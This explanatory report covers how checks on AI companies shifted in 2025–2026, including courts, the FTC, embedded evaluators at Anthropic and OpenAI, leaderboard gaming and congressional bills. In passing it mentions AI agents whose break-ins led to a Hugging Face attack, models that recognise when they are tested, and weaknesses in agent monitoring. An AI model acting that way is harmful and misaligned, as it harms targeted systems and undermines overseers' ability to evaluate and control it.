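The best-known count of compliance with the courts comes from a July 2025 *Washington Post* investigation. It found 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration, and accusations in 57 of them that the administration had defied or resisted court oversight. Asym Intel's *World Democracy Monitor* (2026), citing Freedom House, summarizes the investigation as finding that the administration had done so in over a third of the cases it lost.

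A third is a lot, but the count includes slow responses, misleading statements to judges and evidence that officials failed to produce, so the government openly refused to obey less often than that. The count covers only the first six months of the term, and there is no similar count for earlier presidents. The administration has denied defying the courts.

Kilmar Abrego Garcia's case shows how the government can delay complying with a court order. It deported him to El Salvador in March 2025, despite an order forbidding it, and admitted this was a mistake. In April the Supreme Court said the government must "facilitate" his release. Officials argued for weeks about what that word required, and he returned only in June, when the government charged him with smuggling migrants. In a separate case, a judge found probable cause to hold officials in contempt for not turning deportation flights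 around, but appeals judges twice interrupted his inquiry.

Other rulings did change what the government was doing:

| Ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|
| In spring 2025, the Supreme Court stopped the government from deporting a group of Venezuelans under a wartime law of 1798 | The men stayed in the United States while their case continued |
| In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let Trump use the National Guard in the Chicago area | Trump announced within days that the troops would leave |
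| In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law didn't authorise Trump's tariffs | Trump ended those tariffs and imposed new ones under another law |
| In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Lisa Cook | Cook remained at the Federal Reserve |

These cases suggest that the administration generally accepts clear defeats in the Supreme Court, even on policies it cares about greatly. Most complaints of resistance come from lower courts, whose orders the government can appeal and which often have to supervise many small steps. A government may look for another legal route to the same goal, so the new tariffs were not defiance, but somebody has to bring a new lawsuit to challenge them.

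The administration has also pressured the lawyers who argue these cases. In 2025, Trump issued orders that punished several large law firms, partly for their past clients and staff. Four firms sued, and each won before a different judge. Nine others made agreements with the White House and together promised about $940 million of free legal work for causes it supported. The courts remained independent in all four cases, but that doesn't help clients whose cases lawyers are afraid to take. In *The State of Democracy in the United States* (2026), Democracy Forward, which regularly sues the administration, also accuses it of threatening judges.

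Immigration judges work for the Justice Department and, unlike federal judges, don't have lifetime appointments. Asym Intel, again citing Freedom House, reports that the administration dismissed about a seventh of them in 2025. The dismissals leave the immigration courts less independent and with fewer resources.

### Which changes matter for overseeing AI

Courts can enforce a ruling against a developer more easily than one against a president. If OpenAI lost to California and refused to change its testing, a judge could fine it and the state could seize its money. The government's uneven record of obeying judges therefore matters less for cases against AI companies than for cases like Anthropic's, in which a developer seeks protection from the government. *Slaughter* doesn't affect California's lawsuit, because an elected state official brought it in a state court.

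The change in grant review could matter more over time. Outside researchers who test models often depend on public money, and they are among the few experts whom the developers don't pay. An appointee who wants American AI companies to grow quickly could reject a proposal to look for faults in their products. The labour statistics matter more narrowly, as the main public evidence on whether AI is replacing workers. Developers and governments both have a preferred answer to that question.

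The loss of independence matters most directly at the FTC, which can sue an AI company for deceiving customers and can demand information without suing first. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI's parent company, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Trump had already fired Slaughter and Bedoya by then, so a commission under the president's control may still scrutinize AI companies.

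By contrast, in December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order that had required Rytr, an AI writing company, to stop offering a service that could produce fake customer reviews. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House had asked the commission to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. Politics may not fully explain the cancellation, because the two Republican commissioners in 2024 had opposed the order. But an outsider can no longer tell whether a commissioner changed a policy out of conviction or to keep the job.

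The same doubt now applies to the investigative demand that Anthropic disclosed in its share filing. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and he can remove any of the commissioners who decide how far the FTC's investigation goes. No public evidence shows that politics prompted the demand. But before June, both Anthropic and a competitor that wanted it investigated could have cited the commissioners' legal protection against removal as a reason to expect a fair decision.

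Under *Slaughter*, Congress could give a new AI regulator a large budget, expert staff and the power to block a dangerous model, but it couldn't stop a president from firing the regulator's head for using that power against a favoured company. The licensing body in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market would have the same weakness if it were federal. A state could still protect its own regulator, although the federal government is contesting state AI laws.

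Roberts made one exception, which is that Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work. Congress could set up an office that tests models and reports to lawmakers, much as the Government Accountability Office audits federal spending for them. The office would have no power to fine a developer or stop a release, but the president couldn't order it to keep a bad result secret.

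## Are the institutions that check AI companies being weakened?

Congress has no such office yet, and most outside testers of frontier models have no legal right to access them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, for example, describes the company's agreements with the American and British government institutes as voluntary.

Checks like these can weaken without anyone abolishing them. Evaluators can come to depend on the companies they test, reviewers and judges can receive more AI-written work than they have time to examine, and politicians can block the laws that would hold developers to account.

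### Who pays the evaluators

METR depends on donations. Its funders include charitable foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

Developers also give METR a large amount of free AI usage. METR could now afford to pay for much of it, but no customer can buy access to unreleased models. METR therefore depends on developers more for access than for income.

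Some other evaluators have closer commercial links to the industry. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive their developers, began with philanthropic grants and now also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, has agreed to work within OpenAI, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this arrangement to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

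Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't need developers' money. The UK institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, while Congress gave the US institute's predecessor $10 million in 2024. But public funding doesn't guarantee access to models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK institute for testing.

Houser doubts METR for a different reason. She thinks its staff, like the AI companies, see AI as a mysterious and dangerous new being, and that this view distracts people from the companies' own choices, such as removing safeguards before a test. Evaluators and developers' safety teams do come from the same small field, so they may share blind spots even when the developers don't pay the evaluators. But few people outside that field know how to test these models.

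### Days before release, months inside the company

Evaluators have less time with a finished model than they used to. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but only days with newer models. One of GPT-4's testers said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months.

Testing periods have stayed short since then. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight days for Opus 4.5 that November and three working days for Opus 4.6 in early 2026. A team can run a prepared set of tests in three days but has little time to follow up a strange result.

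Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a long test of the final model would come too late. The attack on Hugging Face happened during development, and many dangers depend on both the models and how a company monitors them. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

Developers have begun to allow some of this after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised it in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees now have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

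OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

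OpenAI's programme gives evaluators much less access than Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

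### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators have gained more control over their reports, although companies can still remove evidence from them.

| Evaluation | What the company controls |
|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR's report on four developers' internal AI agents, early 2026 | Each developer could redact its information or withdraw silently, but could not veto the report |
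| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact information, and METR could say that it had |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce's assessment at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

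Progress has been uneven. METR published its report on four developers without giving them a right of approval, but the developer of GPT-5.6 Sol had that right over METR's later evaluation of the model (2026).

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't examine the redacted evidence.

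METR also admits to softening its work a little. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR relies on good relationships with developers. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar reason to please the plants they inspected, although they depended on the plants for pay, while METR depends on developers for access.

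Still, METR does publish criticism of AI companies. In May 2026, it concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim about the danger of AI automating research, and Anthropic was expected to revise the public version. METR staff have also tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and reported new weaknesses in both.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before publishing them. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a delay without a deadline would let a company postpone publication of any embarrassing result.

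Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that better access won't be enough. If developers choose the evaluators and decide how much risk is acceptable, a rival company or government has little reason to trust the results. Models that recognise when they are being tested also make any evaluator's results harder to interpret.

### Picking the best of 27 scores

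Developers can also mislead the public by choosing which results to show. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

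Luck alone can raise a score this way. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions of a model, and random variation in the votes typically moves each score by about 10 points. If the company publishes the highest score, that score will on average be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the ranking's data. Developers can use this data to train models that please the voters. Meta had gone further and submitted a version of Llama 4 designed for conversation, which reached second place. The downloadable version was ranked later and came 32nd.

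LMArena, which runs the ranking, tightened its rules after the Llama 4 episode. It disputed several of the paper's figures and said any developer could test models privately. It promised to change how it selects models for comparison, but it didn't end private testing. LMArena has since started selling evaluations to AI developers, so it earns money from companies that want to do well in its ranking. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026.

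Several Cohere employees co-wrote the paper, and Cohere develops AI models that LMArena ranks. They had an interest in finding the ranking unfair, but they also knew it well enough to notice the problem. This is how a referee institution should work, but nobody independent could decide the dispute or force LMArena to change.

### AI-written papers and reviews

Scientific conferences are receiving far more papers than before. In November 2026, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, compared with about 800 in earlier editions. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each paper would get about half as much review time.

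In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the organisers say they think AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may therefore submit at most five papers, and one author of each paper must explain it in a video. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The rules are experimental. A video tests whether somebody understands a paper, but not whether its proof is correct.

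AI conferences face the same problem. NeurIPS ran an AI detector on the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. The detector flagged 273, or 28.2 per cent, as substantially AI-written. Even if it wrongly flagged one human-written paper in 50, only about 19 of the 273 would be errors. NeurIPS now requires authors who make significant use of AI to document how they used it.

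Other organisers limit the number of papers. ICLR, another leading AI conference, allows each author up to 20 submissions for 2027, and only one if the author has never published at a major AI conference. According to The Decoder, the preprint archive arXiv now requires proof that a journal or conference has accepted a computer science review article before hosting it. Such limits protect reviewers' time, but they can also keep out good work by newcomers. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, also observes that papers produced almost entirely by AI increasingly match the quality of those at major conferences.

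Peer reviewers also use AI. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), a report in *Nature*, describes an analysis of about 75,800 reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. Pangram, which makes AI detectors, classified 21 per cent as entirely AI-written. A review written by a model may still be useful, but if many reviewers use the same model, an author may in effect get only one opinion from several reviews.

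AI can also help human reviewers write better reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the ICLR 2025 conference in which an AI system commented on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. The system pointed out vague criticisms, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks, and reviewers decided what to change. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27 per cent revised their reviews. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative, and discussions between authors and reviewers became longer.

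This is good evidence because the organisers chose the reviews at random. It doesn't show that the conference accepted better papers, which is much harder to measure. Woodruff's *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* describes how STOC tried giving authors AI feedback before they submit. That could save reviewers from spending time on mistakes the authors would have corrected themselves.

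### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed court documents that cite cases made up by AI systems. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. It held about 120 decisions in May 2025 and more than 1,200 by April 2026.

The increase partly reflects greater attention to the problem, and the number is still tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of civil cases that American federal courts close each year. However, the database includes only fabrications that somebody noticed. An invented case is fairly easy to catch, because the other side's lawyer can look it up. Finding a real case that an AI system has subtly misdescribed takes much longer.

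AI errors in judges' own work are more serious. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that their staff had used AI to prepare and that contained false information. Lawyers in the cases spotted the errors, so the contest between the parties still worked as a check, though it may work less well when one side can't afford a lawyer.

### Washington against the states

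On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list them. States that keep these laws could also lose some federal broadband money. But a president can't repeal a state law, so the laws will stand unless judges strike them down, Congress overrides them or the states give in.

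Its clearest effect has been in Colorado. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The next month, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one before the original took effect. Businesses and the state's governor had wanted changes since 2024, so the lawsuit wasn't the only cause.

Other states have continued to pass laws. About a week after the order, New York's governor signed a law on frontier models that takes effect in January 2027. Illinois and California followed with their audit laws in July and September 2026, and California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Congress has also been reluctant to block state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

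The order may also have discouraged state legislators from introducing bills by making them fear a lawsuit or the loss of federal money, but nobody can count the bills that were never introduced.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By February 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to state elections through its own political groups. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

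On these early figures, opponents of strict regulation had more than nine times the amount Anthropic gave to its supporters. But the donations show that AI companies don't all want the same laws. Anthropic's donation isn't necessarily selfless, since a company can support a rule that would cost its rivals more than itself.

The effect of election spending is hard to measure, even though the spending itself is easy to count. A well-funded candidate may have won without the money, and a politician may drop a bill to avoid becoming a target before any money is spent.

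### Staff who resigned or lost their jobs

Employees are often the first to know when a company is taking a serious risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote him accusing the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his job. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

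A resignation can inform outsiders while weakening the company's internal checks. Former employees can speak more freely, and Coxon's warning drew wide public attention. But former employees can no longer object in meetings or read new test results. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment testing at Anthropic, chose to stay, although he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

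In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's short-term interests. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns.

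The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators, and the new assessments at OpenAI depend partly on such conversations. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

However, METR has more access to OpenAI than it had before the July attack, which OpenAI brought it in to investigate. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents.

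### New powers in Europe

The European Union has given a public body more power over frontier developers than the United States has. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €40 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.2 billion, hundreds of times the $3 million maximum for repeated violations in Illinois.

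The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month over their agents' break-ins.

Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including tests of unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the investigations could fail, because the Commission can inspect a model on sale but not the internal testing in which the Hugging Face attack began.

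### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

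| Proposal | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

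The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce evaluators' dependence on developers, because a company couldn't withdraw access from a government evaluator who wrote a critical report. But most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and developers replace their models much faster than that.

None of the three could stop the president from dismissing the new regulator's head, because of *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Commerce Department is also the one Trump told to list burdensome state AI laws.

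### Which checks have grown or shrunk

Legal powers over AI companies have grown most. The Commission can demand access and impose large fines, several states have passed laws, and California has taken OpenAI to court. But these powers are mostly untested, and developers may take them more seriously once a regulator has fined a company or stopped a release. Evaluators' access has also grown since July 2026, but developers gave it voluntarily and can take most of it back.

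The institutions that check AI companies have most clearly lost time and independence. Evaluators now get days with some finished models where they once had months, FTC commissioners can lose their jobs over an unwelcome decision, and conference reviewers have more papers to judge. The ICLR trial suggests that AI may eventually save reviewers some time, but it can't protect officials from being fired.

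Some of the most important changes leave no public record, such as when a researcher decides not to call METR, an evaluator drops an unflattering claim or a legislator decides not to introduce a bill. Anonymous annual surveys of developers' safety staff, run by an organisation that the companies don't fund, could at least measure whether people who see a problem still feel able to report it.
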